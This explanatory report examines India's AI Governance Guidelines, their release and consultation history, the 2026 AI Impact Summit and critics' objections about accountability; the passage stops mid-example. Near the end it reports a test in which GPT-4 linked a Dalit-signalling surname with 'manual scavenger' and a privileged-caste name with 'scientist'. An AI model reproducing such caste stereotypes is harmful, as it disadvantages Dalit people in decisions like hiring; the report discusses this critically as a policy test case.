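# Criticism of India's AI Governance Guidelines after the February 2026 AI Impact Summit

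## The guidelines, the summit and the February 2026 criticism

The India AI Governance Guidelines are a national framework for developing and using artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published them on 5 November 2025 and promoted them again in February 2026, when New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting of governments and companies. The guidelines are based on seven principles, which the government calls sutras (Sanskrit for short maxims). They create no new legal duties.

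Around the time of the summit, several commentators objected to the guidelines. They argued that the public had little say in the text and that nothing in it binds companies or the state. They doubted that India has the infrastructure and institutions to carry out the guidelines, and some complained that the summit had moved attention from AI safety to the use of AI for development.

### Authors and legal status

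The guidelines came out of a process that began in 2023, when the government formed an advisory group on AI under its Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee of the group prepared a draft report, which MeitY opened for public comment in January 2025. In July 2025 the ministry appointed a drafting committee to review the comments and write a final version. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the engineering institute IIT Madras, chaired the committee. He and two other members, Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma, had also sat on the earlier subcommittee. This history comes from an annex to the final text, Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues' *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025).

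The annex lists eleven people. Five worked for MeitY, its IndiaAI programme or the Department of Telecommunications, and two held fellowships at NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. The other four are Ravindran; Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal; Sharma, who co-founded the software think tank iSPIRT; and Kalika Bali. The annex lists Bali as an adviser to IndiaAI, but the government's announcement, the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), lists Bali as a researcher at Microsoft Research India. Nobody in the annex represents a rights group, a consumer body or a trade union.

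The guidelines are recommendations, so ignoring them is not in itself illegal. The committee relies largely on voluntary measures such as industry codes, technical standards and self-certification, and it lists their "lack of legal enforceability or punitive action" among their defining features. Companies must still follow India's existing laws. For example, the committee says that the Information Technology Act and the criminal code apply to deepfakes that impersonate someone, and that the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) applies to models trained on personal data without consent. It therefore concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, described the policy more loosely at the launch as "using existing legislation wherever possible".

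The committee left room for binding rules. It expected that regulators might make some voluntary measures mandatory "as the industry matures", and it listed new laws among its long-term actions. In October 2026 the government began to move in that direction when the IT minister promised a consultation paper on regulation (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). Sector regulators can also adopt the principles themselves. On 30 October 2026 the telecom regulator published draft guidelines on responsible AI, which appear, based on Rai (2026), *TRAI & AI*, to build on the seven sutras.

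### The seven sutras

The committee took its principles from the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank. A committee of the bank had published a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence, or FREE-AI, in August 2025, with seven sutras for the use of AI in finance. Ravindran's committee kept all seven and adapted them to apply to every sector:

1. Trust is the foundation: without trust, innovation and adoption will stagnate.
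2. People first: AI systems should be designed around people, stay under human oversight and empower those who use them.
3. Innovation over restraint: other things being equal, responsible innovation comes before caution.
4. Fairness and equity: AI should promote inclusive development and avoid discrimination.
5. Accountability: responsibility is clear, and regulators enforce the rules.
6. Understandable by design: users and regulators get explanations they can follow.
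7. Safety, resilience and sustainability: systems withstand shocks and do not waste resources.

Most of these would fit almost any country's AI principles. The third is more distinctive because it sets a priority, though a narrower one than its title suggests. The preference applies only when all else is equal, and only to "responsible" innovation, which the committee ties to raising overall benefit and reducing potential harm. The principle does not explain how a regulator should tell when two options are otherwise equal.

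### The four parts and the three bodies

Part 1 of the document sets out the sutras. Part 2, the longest, contains the analysis and most of the recommendations, grouped under six "pillars": infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions.

Under the first two pillars, which concern supply, the committee wants wider access to data and computing power, tax rebates and loans to help small firms adopt AI, and training for officials, police and the public. It concedes that officials and regulators often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate AI purchases or oversee deployments.

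The policy pillar is the most concrete. In it, the committee says that existing law covers many risks and lists places where it may not. The Information Technology Act of 2000, for instance, gives "intermediaries" immunity for content that other people post. The definition of an intermediary is broad enough to include search engines and cyber cafes, but it was not written for systems that generate content themselves. The committee thinks the immunity would not protect many such systems and asks for an amendment. It also wants a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, because a model that analyses radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus. On copyright, it leans towards an exception that would let developers train models on protected works, with safeguards for the owners, but it leaves the decision to another government committee.

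Under risk mitigation, the committee sorts the dangers into malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control over AI systems, and threats to national security. It proposes a risk classification specific to India and a national database of AI incidents, to which organisations could report without fear of penalties. It also promotes what the government calls a techno-legal approach, which enforces rules partly through the design of the technology. For example, AI-generated images could carry a built-in label, or a data-sharing system could release records only with a consent token. The accountability pillar adds a graded system of liability, in which a firm's responsibility depends on what it does, how risky that activity is and how much care it took.

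Part 3 is an action plan without calendar dates. The short-term steps are new institutions, a review of legal gaps and "clear liability regimes"; the medium-term steps are common standards, a working incident database and amended laws; and the long-term step is new laws. Part 4 gives six pieces of advice to industry and six to regulators. Firms should obey the law, adopt voluntary measures, set up a channel for complaints and publish transparency reports. Regulators should concentrate on real and present harm and avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they find them necessary.

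The guidelines rely on three bodies. The AI Governance Group would be a small, permanent body of ministries and regulators, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, that coordinates policy across government. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) would advise it on new capabilities, risks and gaps in the law. The IndiaAI Safety Institute would test AI systems, draft standards and represent India in the international network of such institutes. Only the first two were new proposals; the drafting committee described the institute as "recently established" and asked the government to fund it properly. None of the three would impose penalties, because enforcement stays with the existing regulators, such as the Reserve Bank in finance. The government created the first two in April 2026, renaming the group the AI Governance and Economic Group.

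### One text, two release dates

Ajay Kumar Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, unveiled the guidelines on 5 November 2025, and the Press Information Bureau announced them that afternoon with a link to the full text. Many accounts wrongly date them to February 2026, a mistake that began with the government. Lawyers were advising clients on the guidelines within days, as in AZB & Partners' note of 13 November, *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025). A week before the summit, the government's own *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (Press Information Bureau, 2026) described the guidelines as an existing document.

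On 15 February, the Press Information Bureau's research unit published a briefing with the same title as the original, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). Its introduction refers to guidelines "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026", but its reference list leads to the November file.

Some newsrooms relied on the introduction and reported the guidelines as new. Asianet Newsable's *India's AI Governance Guidelines to Foster Safe, Trusted Innovation* (2026) said the same day that India had "released new AI Governance Guidelines". The news agency IANS correctly called the document an "official explainer" in Lokmat Times' *India aims to achieve 'AI for All' via 7-Sutra roadmap* (2026). The error persisted well after the summit, including in the specialist press. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by the privacy profession's trade body, IAPP, still said the guidelines came out "during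 the AI Impact Summit earlier this year".

The briefing adds no new policy. It summarizes the November text, with the same sutras, parts, pillars and recommended bodies, and differs only in details.

| | November 2025 text | February 2026 briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Human control, under "people first" | Humans should have "final control", as far as possible | Humans should retain "meaningful control", wherever possible |
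| Separate AI law | Not needed at this stage | No statement |
| Voluntary measures | May become mandatory later | No statement on later conversion |
| Rules on AI-generated content | Experts should develop standards; the new bodies should review the law | Lists the 2026 amendment to the IT Rules among existing policy |
| AI Safety Institute | "Recently established" | Listed among new institutions to establish |
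| AIKosh, the state's data platform | 1,500 datasets, 217 models | More than 9,500 datasets, 273 models |
| Processors available to developers | 38,231 | More than 38,000, with a target of 100,000 |

The only substantial addition in the briefing is its mention of the amendment to the IT Rules for online platforms, which is a separate legal instrument. "Meaningful" control is arguably weaker than "final" control, but a press office's paraphrase cannot amend a committee's report, and the difference matters less because neither version is binding. The omissions had a more practical effect. A journalist relying only on the briefing would learn that the committee's mandate included public feedback, but not that MeitY had published a draft in January 2025 or received more than 2,500 submissions on it.

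### The AI Impact Summit

The summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series, after Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, Seoul and Paris, and the first held in the Global South. Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the accompanying exhibition at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre on the first day, according to the Press Information Bureau. *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Rai, 2026), a paper for the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, puts attendance at about 300,000 people, including about 20 heads of state and delegations from more than 80 countries.

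The organisers chose people, planet and progress as the summit's three themes. "People" stood for AI that protects rights and widens access to services, "planet" for energy-efficient systems and climate uses, and "progress" for productivity and inclusive growth. The government called these themes sutras, the same name it used for the seven principles in its guidelines. The summit also had seven working groups, called "chakras". One of them dealt with safe and trusted AI, but the summit's main emphasis was development. Singh (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, welcomed this emphasis as a legitimate basis for international cooperation.

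### The two critiques

Criticism of the guidelines began before the summit. Tech Policy Press' *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing* called them "light on details", and Malhotra (2025), in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, offered a more sympathetic assessment in December. In February, just before the summit opened, two civil-society groups, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation, published a long report, *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026). It covered many more subjects than the two articles discussed below, including mass surveillance, and questioned whether public spending on AI would break up concentrations of power or, in a phrase quoted in Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India's AI governance* (2026), "create new monopolies domestically".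 The two articles are shorter, but between them they contain most of the objections that recur elsewhere.

The first is an opinion piece by Nandita Haksar, National Herald's *Is India ready for AI?* Haksar is a lawyer, human rights activist and author who has studied the effects of AI in India for several years, especially in the car industry. She wrote after the summit had closed, so no earlier than 20 February 2026. Jawaharlal Nehru founded National Herald in 1938, and the paper remains close to the Indian National Congress, the main opposition party. Haksar does not write as a party spokesperson. She treats the quarrel between Congress and the ruling BJP over a protest at the venue as one more distraction, along with the traffic jams and the university professor who passed off a Chinese robot dog as the university's own design. Her charges are these:

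- The government set up the framework without transparency, and hardly anyone has told the public what the AI Governance Group will do.
- Nobody has explained how the group will protect human rights or answer to the people and Parliament.
- The government should have built a robust legal framework before inviting large technology companies to invest.
- Large companies will not regulate themselves, and India's legislature, courts, media and civil society are not equipped to make them.
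- Hospitals and colleges are not ready for AI.
- AI may deepen divisions of caste, religion and gender. She cites a Times of India report in which the model GPT-4 matched a Brahmin-sounding name with "scientist" and a Dalit one with "manual scavenger".

She also opens with the summit's declared move from AI safety to AI for development, though she spends little time on it.

The second article, The Federal's *India's AI governance guidelines promise ambitious vision, but uneven road ahead*, is an analysis. More than half of it explains the guidelines and compares them with the rules in Europe, the United States and Asia. The copy on the news site's publishing platform carries neither a byline nor a date. The writer treats the summit's declaration as already public, which points to the end of the summit or soon after. It is a different piece from the column against data centres that The Federal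 (2026) also ran, whose author and date, T. K. Arun and 16 February, appear with the reprint, Arun (2026), in *Beyond the Data Centre Boom*. The Federal professes no party line, and the notice under that column promises views "from all sides of the spectrum". The analysis makes five objections:

- No public debate or consultation preceded the guidelines, in spite of the "people first" sutra.
- The laws they lean on are themselves in dispute. The DPDP Act and the IT Rules both face challenges in the Supreme Court, and a new amendment cuts the time for removing online content to three hours.
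- Foreign data centres would strain energy and water supplies, and without its own foundation models India would depend on technology that others could withhold in a conflict.
- Dominant companies can defy a regulator. The airline IndiGo, with 65 per cent of India's air passengers, grounded more than 5,000 flights in December 2025 when it had to follow safety rules.
- India can hardly shape the governance of AI without being a major AI power.

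The article also wrongly says that Ravindran's committee adopted "the four sutras" of the Reserve Bank's FREE-AI committee. There were seven sutras, and Ravindran's committee adapted all of them; four is the number of parts in the document. The article gives the correct number elsewhere.

Haksar and The Federal also get the guidelines' release date wrong. Haksar places it at the summit and The Federal on 15 February, but the guidelines had been public since November 2025. Their quotations suggest that both relied on the February briefing. The Federal's phrase about AI that should "strengthen human agency and reflect societal values" replaced the committee's own wording in that briefing, and Haksar's description of a "principle-based, techno-legal approach" follows the briefing's introduction almost word for word. The Federal also says the guidelines were based on a paper from the Principal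 Scientific Adviser's office, but that paper came out in January 2026, after the guidelines.

The two articles differ in tone more than their lists suggest. Haksar answers the question in her headline with a no. The Federal considers the direction of the guidelines sound, and ends with Ashish Tulsankar, an AI entrepreneur in Mumbai, who is "mildly hopeful overall". He thinks serious companies will treat the guidelines as a real design specification, but many smaller organisations lack the people and money to do the same "until something forces them to".

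## Was the public consulted?

MeitY asked for public comments on a draft it published in January 2025, so critics who say there was no consultation are wrong. The record does support a narrower complaint, that the ministry adopted a substantially different text ten months later without asking for comments on it.

### What counts as consultation

*A Score Card for Pre-Legislative Consultation* (Dandekar and Vasudev, 2025) treats the publication of a draft as the core of public consultation. A full process has five parts. People need notice that a draft exists and that they may respond to it, enough time to read it and reply, and access, meaning a language they can read and a way of replying that they can use. The government should then publish the comments, so that outsiders can see who asked for what, and give its reasons for accepting or rejecting the main points.

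An expert committee is not a substitute for public consultation. It may interview companies, academics and officials, but it chooses whom to hear, and nobody else can respond to a text they have not seen. Publicity is not consultation either, because it tells people about a decision the government has already made. The Federal conflates the two when, just after denying that any consultation took place, it adds that the preparatory reports "didn't make the headlines either". That may be true, but a consultation can be open to everyone and still get little press coverage.

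### The Federal's argument

The argument is that the "people first" sutra requires public debate before the government adopts a framework, and that none of the preparatory documents went through such a debate. If both are true, the government broke its own principle.

The writer names two preparatory documents. One is the Reserve Bank's August 2025 report, from which the seven sutras come, and the other is a paper that the Principal Scientific Adviser's office published on 23 January 2026. The writer leaves out the January 2025 draft report, on which the government did ask for comments.

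The Federal is largely right about the Reserve Bank. The bank set up its committee in December 2024 and published the report in August 2025. Its announcement, *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework* (Reserve Bank of India, 2025), said the committee had held "extensive deliberations with diverse stakeholders". KPMG (2025) lists these as academics, policymakers, corporate bodies and government officials. The bank also surveyed financial technology firms and the institutions it regulates, such as banks and other lenders, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2025). Neither account mentions bank customers. Consulting experts and industry is normal for a technical report on finance, but it falls short of public consultation.

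The January 2026 paper came out eleven weeks after the guidelines and deals with the techno-legal approach already adopted in the guidelines. If the adviser's office failed to consult anyone on the paper, that is a criticism of the paper and has no bearing on how the guidelines were developed.

### The 2025 comment period

MeitY published the draft, the *Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*, on 6 January 2025 and at first allowed comments until 27 January. National newspapers covered it, including Hindustan Times (2025), which described the proposals in detail and gave the deadline. Nagar (2025) reported in *MeitY extends deadline for public comments* that respondents had asked for more time and that the ministry moved the deadline to 27 February shortly before it passed. The public had 52 days in all, although anyone who planned around the original date had only three weeks.

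Some organisations had been involved earlier. In its submission, *Feedback on the "AI Governance Guidelines Development Report"* (2025), the international digital-rights group Access Now thanked MeitY for including it in a roundtable on AI safety in October 2024, three months before the draft came out.

The number of responses is less clear. On 19 March 2025 Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told the lower house of Parliament that the ministry had received more than 100 suggestions, according to Storyboard18 (2025). In November the drafting committee reported more than 2,500 submissions. Late responses are unlikely to explain the difference, since the comment period had closed three weeks before Prasada spoke.

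The two officials may have been counting different things. Respondents commented on the draft section by section, so a single organisation could make many separate points. But 2,500 comments from about 100 respondents would mean some 25 points each, and Access Now's submission had only seven numbered points. The wording also fits this explanation poorly, because one would expect "suggestions" to outnumber "submissions", not the reverse. Prasada's figure may instead have been provisional, or a very low minimum. Neither Prasada nor the committee explained the count. The committee's figure is later and comes from the people who reviewed the responses, so it is probably the better guide to the volume of comments, though it does not necessarily represent 2,500 different people or organisations. On either figure, the claim that nobody was asked is false.

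The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025), one of the two groups behind the critical report published before the summit, made the most detailed objections to the process. It said that it and other civil-society organisations had pressed for the extension, and that the process still excluded many people. The ministry took comments only through an online form and issued its documents only in English. In the foundation's view, this kept out marginalised communities, smaller businesses and people who do not speak English. It asked for:

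- documents in several languages;
- offline options such as public hearings;
- publication of every submission;
- a chance for respondents to comment on each other's submissions.

The foundation also complained that the draft did not make clear whether it replaced the government's earlier AI policy papers or added to them.

The Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation, was friendlier. In *Comments and recommendations to the Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*, Mohandas, Sengupta and Sinha (2025) called the draft "a welcome step" and hoped for further opportunities to comment. They were more worried about who would be heard afterwards, because the draft proposed a technical secretariat inside MeitY with some experts drawn from industry. Mohandas and her colleagues saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the body meant to oversee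 them. They suggested capping the share of industry representatives, fully disclosing the experts' affiliations, and including civil society.

They also objected to the draft's principle of "digital by design governance". They argued that India has lower literacy and less internet access than the countries whose principles the draft borrowed, so a digital-first approach could exclude large numbers of people. Their argument was about public services, but it applies equally to a consultation that accepts comments only through a web form.

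Others were more positive. The legal-services group SFLC.in opened its submission, *Recommendations on Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), by recognising the government's efforts "to build discourse and invite comments". After the final text appeared, Bhattacharjee (2025) praised India in *India's New AI Guidelines* for choosing "participatory governance over prescriptive regulation". That phrase fairly describes a policy that relies on cooperation with industry, but it is little evidence of how far the public took part in writing it.

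### What happened to the comments

At the launch in November, Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who runs the IndiaAI Mission, said that the first committee had opened its draft to the public and that the response was "a clear sign of strong engagement across sectors". The Press Information Bureau quoted him as saying that the government then formed a second committee "to review these inputs and refine the final guidelines".

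The committee changed the January draft more than "refine" suggests. *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), a news report on the launch, called the final text "a significantly changed revision". The draft had emphasised minimising the risks of AI, while the final version put innovation first, with guardrails. The committee also removed much of the draft's material from NITI Aayog and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles many governments use.

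The most important change for the purposes of consultation was that the committee replaced the draft's principles with the Reserve Bank's seven sutras, the most contestable of which is "innovation over restraint". The draft's principles drew on the OECD's and included transparency, "safety, reliability and robustness" and "inclusive and sustainable innovation". Access Now strongly supported them and welcomed their emphasis on people's rights. The bank published the sutras on 13 August 2025, five and a half months after the comment period closed, so nobody responding to the draft could have commented on them as a basis for national policy.

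Some of the other changes do match what respondents had asked for.

| Request | Who made it | November 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Set out what counts as AI | Mohandas and colleagues | The glossary defines AI |
| Emphasise keeping humans in the loop | Mohandas and colleagues | "People first" calls for human oversight and, as far as possible, final human control |
| Develop copyright exceptions suited to AI training | Mohandas and colleagues | Leans towards an exception, but leaves the decision to another committee |
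| Treat high-risk systems differently from low-risk ones | Internet Freedom Foundation | Proposes a risk classification specific to India |
| Require outside audits and impact assessments by law | Internet Freedom Foundation | Lists audits among voluntary measures |
| Consider civil society for the technical secretariat | Mohandas and colleagues | Lists no such secretariat among the institutions |
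| Consult more widely when modifying and finalising the principles | Access Now | No second round of comments |

These matches do not show that the comments caused the changes. The committee may have adopted the wording of "People first", for example, only because it came with the Reserve Bank's sutras. A written reply to the comments would have settled the question, but the committee did not include one in the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. The document's six annexes cover matters such as foreign AI policies, existing Indian laws and technical standards, and none reproduces, summarises or answers the comments.

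The annex on the committee's background lists only the kinds of respondents: government bodies, academic institutions, think tanks, industry associations, private companies and "individual stakeholders". It has no category for civil-society groups, although several responded. The main text comes closest to describing the feedback in its discussion of copyright, where the committee says public consultations produced "strong and divergent views" from technology companies, publishers, creators and civil society.

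Some respondents published their submissions, including the groups already mentioned and the non-profit IT for Change, which posted highlights in *Submission to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology*. These documents show what digital-rights groups wanted, but they are a poor guide to the 2,500 submissions as a whole, especially to what companies and industry associations asked for. A reader cannot tell whether the move towards innovation reflected most of the comments, a few influential ones or the committee's own preference.

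The missing reply matters more because Ravindran led the subcommittee that wrote the draft and also chaired the committee that reviewed the comments on it. Revising one's own work is not improper, but his dual role gives outsiders more reason to want an explanation.

MeitY did not hold a second round of comments. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology closes consultation* (2025) goes directly from the close of comments in February to adoption in November. But MeitY had held a second round before, on a 2020 framework for non-personal data, meaning data that does not identify individuals. The MeitY expert committee that drafted the framework took comments until September, then published a revised report in December for another round.

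That earlier case also shows how hard it can be to obtain comments that a ministry has not published. Anushka Jain requested the first-round responses under the Right to Information Act, India's freedom of information law, and the ministry replied that it did not hold them. In *Anushka Jain vs Ministry Of Electronics & Information Technology*, the information commissioner, Sarna (2022), rejected that answer and ordered the ministry to send a suitable reply within ten days, but did not require it to release the comments. The news site MediaNama (2024) later asked for the responses to a ministry call for submissions on AI. Its report on the request pointed to another obstacle, the Act's exemption for information held in a "fiduciary relationship", or position of trust.

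### Did the 2014 consultation policy apply?

The Internet Freedom Foundation cited India's Pre-Legislative Consultation Policy, in place since February 2014, when it asked for a longer and more accessible consultation. According to Frontdesk's summary of the policy, ministries should publish draft legislation for at least 30 days, with a note explaining the main legal provisions in simple language. If a law affects a specific group, the ministry should publicise the draft widely enough to reach that group. Ministries should also post a summary of the comments on their websites.

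On a strict reading, the policy did not apply to the guidelines. According to the passage quoted in Sarna's decision, ministries are to follow it before they submit a "legislative proposal". The Ministry of Corporate Affairs (2024) understood the policy to cover both acts of Parliament and the rules that ministries make under them. The guidelines are neither, since they create no legal duties. Dandekar and Vasudev describe the policy more broadly, as encouraging ministries to seek feedback on "draft laws and policies". On that reading, the guidelines would fall within its spirit. The policy would matter more if a bill followed the consultation paper on AI regulation that the IT minister promised in October 2026.

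The policy is still a useful yardstick. The original three-week window would have fallen short of the 30-day minimum, but the extended one comfortably exceeded it. MeitY did less well on reaching the people affected, because it used one language and one online form. By contrast, the government issued its press release about the finished guidelines in Hindi, Urdu, Marathi, Tamil and Malayalam as well as English. MeitY also published the final guidelines without the summary of comments that the policy calls for.

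MeitY's 52-day comment period on a non-binding document was more consultation than most Indian legislation has had, but that standard is low. *The need and means for Pre-Legislative Consultation in India*, a study of the years 2014 to 2023, found that the country's pre-legislative consultation policy was non-binding and often overlooked, and that the law ministry kept no records of consultations. According to an older count in The Hindu, the government had introduced 227 of 301 bills without any prior consultation since adopting the policy. At least 40 of the 74 drafts it did publish missed the 30-day minimum for comments.

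### Did the government break its own principle?

The weakest part of The Federal's argument is its appeal to "people first". That sutra mainly concerns the design and oversight of AI systems, and it contains no promise about how the government will write policy. A government that puts people first arguably ought to consult them, but that is The Federal's view of what the phrase should mean, and the committee did not commit to it.

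Critics have a stronger case against two other passages in the same document. In the preface, Sood calls India's approach to AI governance "consensus-driven". In the foreword, Krishnan says the framework is designed to develop through "consistent dialogue between the government, domain experts, industry, and civil society". The public cannot check a claim of consensus without seeing the comments. Civil society could hardly discuss seven principles with the government when it first saw them as national policy on the day the government adopted them.

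The charge is therefore correct, but in a narrower form than The Federal's. The government adopted a different text from the one it had put out for public comment. It contained new principles, and the government published no account of how the comments had shaped it. The harm is limited as long as the guidelines are not binding. It will grow if regulators base their own rules on the sutras without first asking the public whether these are the right principles.

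## Accountability of AI companies without a binding framework

Existing law still binds AI companies in India even though the guidelines are voluntary, so some critics overstate the case when they conclude that these companies are accountable to no one. But that law protects people much better against some harms than others. For example, it provides substantial help to a victim of deepfake fraud but very little to a Dalit applicant whom a hiring program has marked down because of a surname.

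### Principles, promises, duties and remedies

Critics of the guidelines use "accountability" for four different things. Hiring software gives an example of each:

- A principle states what ought to happen. The "fairness and equity" sutra, under which AI systems should not discriminate against anyone, is a principle.
- A voluntary commitment is a company's promise to do something specific, such as testing its software for bias every year. Breaking the promise costs the company nothing except reputation.
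- A legal duty is a requirement that an authority can enforce, for instance by fining a company that skips the test.
- A remedy is what the injured person receives, such as compensation or a fresh decision on the application.

A country can have any of these without the others. For example, a regulator may fine an employer while the rejected job applicant gets nothing, and a court may award damages under general law even if the country has no AI rules.

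In National Herald, Haksar focuses on voluntary commitments and doubts that large companies will regulate themselves. The experts in DT Next's news report on the guidelines, *A roadmap to balance AI progress with accountability*, are more concerned with legal duties. One of them, an AI policy researcher at IIT Madras, told the paper that "trust cannot be built on goodwill alone". Malhotra covers both subjects but is strongest on remedies.

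### Europe and Singapore

Haksar contrasts Singapore, which encourages companies to regulate themselves, with the European Union, which has passed a law. The contrast is fair, though Singapore does not rely entirely on self-regulation, nor the EU entirely on legislation.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 creates legal duties. It classes recruitment software as high-risk, so the developer must examine the training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system for human oversight. An employer that uses the software must tell applicants and monitor how it performs. For most breaches, authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

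The Act does less for the injured person. A rejected applicant can complain to an authority and ask the employer to explain what part the software played, but has to seek compensation under other laws, such as national bans on discrimination. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

The Act's duties also take effect in stages. Bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The rules on recruitment software were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. So when Haksar cited the Act as a contrast in February 2026, its recruitment rules did not yet protect applicants in Europe either.

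Singapore's approach is closer to India's. An annex to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* describes it as voluntary and organised by sector. Singapore's government publishes model frameworks for companies and has developed two testing methods, AI Verify and Veritas, that companies can use to check their own systems for fairness and transparency. No AI law requires companies to follow the frameworks or run the tests.

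Whether AI guidance is binding matters less, however, where another law prohibits the conduct itself. Singapore's Parliament passed a Workplace Fairness Act in 2025 that will bar larger employers from discriminating by race or religion, whether or not they use software. India's AI policy resembles Singapore's, but India has no comparable general civil law against caste discrimination by private employers.

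### What the committee asks of companies

Ravindran's committee spread its requests to companies over several parts of the document. Six of them bear directly on accountability.

| Measure | Who acts | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports | Developers and deployers | The public and other firms; regulators, if the report is confidential | Bad publicity at most |
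| Grievance channels | Organisations that deploy AI | No outside body named | No penalty or route of appeal set out |
| Audits | The firm | The firm itself or an outside auditor | No certification mark |
| Self-certification | The firm | Auditors or standards bodies | No certification mark |
| Incident database | Organisations and individuals, who may report harm | Policymakers, who study the reports for patterns | Nothing, whether a firm reports or stays silent |
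| Graded liability | The government, which must first write the rules | Regulators and courts | Nothing new until the rules become law |

The committee understood that voluntary measures need some pressure behind them. It hoped that competitors and civil society would report violations, and that regulators and parliamentary bodies would question firms about their promises. It also proposed rewards for firms that adopt safeguards, including government certificates, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with some legal immunity. It said binding enforcement "may be necessary" if all this fails. It suggested MeitY could publish a compliance schedule within 9 to 12 months, which would have meant by November 2026.

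Of the six measures, the case for voluntary participation is strongest for the incident database. Firms hide their mistakes when reporting them leads straight to a fine, so the committee wanted reports to be confidential and free of penalties. DT Next objects that no authority has the power to investigate the reports or act on them. That objection is weaker for a database meant to reveal patterns of harm, and the committee asked firms to keep their complaint channels separate from it. The larger problem is that firms with something to hide need not report at all, so the database could fill up with incidents from the most careful companies.

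Graded liability is the most ambitious and least developed proposal. If a developer tests a hiring model for caste bias, finds some and warns its customers, it would presumably carry less of the blame than an employer that ignored the warning. The committee did not say how to weigh a company's function, risk and care against each other, or who would have to prove that the company had been careful. DT Next notes that without a statute the proposal remains advisory.

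The proposal also does not say who should bear the loss when a careful company's AI system harms someone. The committee accepts that AI systems may cause harm "despite reasonable precautions", but if care reduces liability, the people harmed could receive little or no compensation. The committee also mentions, without quite adopting, the Reserve Bank committee's advice to be "tolerant" of first-time or one-off errors in finance. Such leniency may encourage banks to experiment, but it does not help a borrower who was refused a loan because of a faulty model.

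### The laws said to fill the gap

The committee's main answer to criticism that the guidelines lack enforcement powers is that other laws already provide them. Two annexes list these laws, with examples of the harms they cover. The table below shows the usual enforcer of each law.

| Law or rule | AI-related harm | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Information Technology Act and IT Rules | Impersonation by computer, including deepfakes; platforms' failure to deal with unlawful content | Police, courts and MeitY |
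| Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code | Cheating by impersonation, forgery, obscene material, defamation | Police and courts |
| DPDP Act | Use of personal data without consent, including for training | Data Protection Board |
| Consumer Protection Act | Misleading claims about AI products, unfair trade practices, poor service | Central Consumer Protection Authority and consumer commissions |
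| Copyright Act | Use of protected works without permission | Courts, when the owner sues |
| Securities and banking laws | Market manipulation through algorithmic trading | The securities regulator and the Reserve Bank |
| CERT-In Directions of 2022 | Cybersecurity incidents, which organisations must report within six hours | CERT-In, the national computer emergency team |
| Four statutes on discrimination and pay | Discrimination by AI recruitment tools | Depends on the statute |

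Some of these duties are strict. An organisation must report a cyberattack on its AI system within six hours and keep its logs for 180 days, but it has no comparable duty to tell anyone if it discovers that the system has been turning away qualified people for a year. Overall, the listed duties are much stronger on fraud, harmful content and misuse of data than on unfair decisions.

The committee also mixes binding statutes with nonbinding material, citing ethical guidelines from the Indian Council of Medical Research and a voluntary fairness standard from the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body. The standard sets out how to detect and reduce bias in an AI system.

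The DPDP Act, which the committee relies on for personal data, was not yet in force when the guidelines came out. The government issued the necessary rules later that month and initially gave companies up to 18 months to meet the main obligations. The Act also offers little remedy to people whose data a company misuses, because the large penalties the Data Protection Board can impose go to the state.

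The committee, which had itself asked for a review of the gaps, said that the laws' effectiveness depends on "predictable and timely enforcement".

### A surname and a shortlist

Haksar cites a caste test of OpenAI's GPT-4 from the Times of India. The test used a list of professions and two invented people, Usha Bansal and Pinki Ahirwar. With only their names to go on, GPT-4 matched Bansal with "scientist, dentist, and financial analyst" and Ahirwar with "manual scavenger, plumber, and construction worker". Manual scavengers remove human excrement by hand, an illegal practice that employers have long forced on Dalits, the communities once treated as untouchable.

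The newspaper describes Bansal as a Brahmin name. It is better known as a surname of the Agarwals, a trading community, but it still signals a privileged caste, and Ahirwar signals a Dalit one. A more serious limitation is the use of only one pair of names. The result shows that the model had absorbed the stereotype, but not how often the bias appears or how much it would matter to an employer whose software also uses degrees and work experience. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and OpenAI has since replaced it several times, so the result may not hold for current models.

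The example is still a useful test of the law. Suppose a private company uses a model with this bias to rank 500 applications for a financial analyst job, and a well-qualified Dalit applicant lands just below the cut-off because of her surname.

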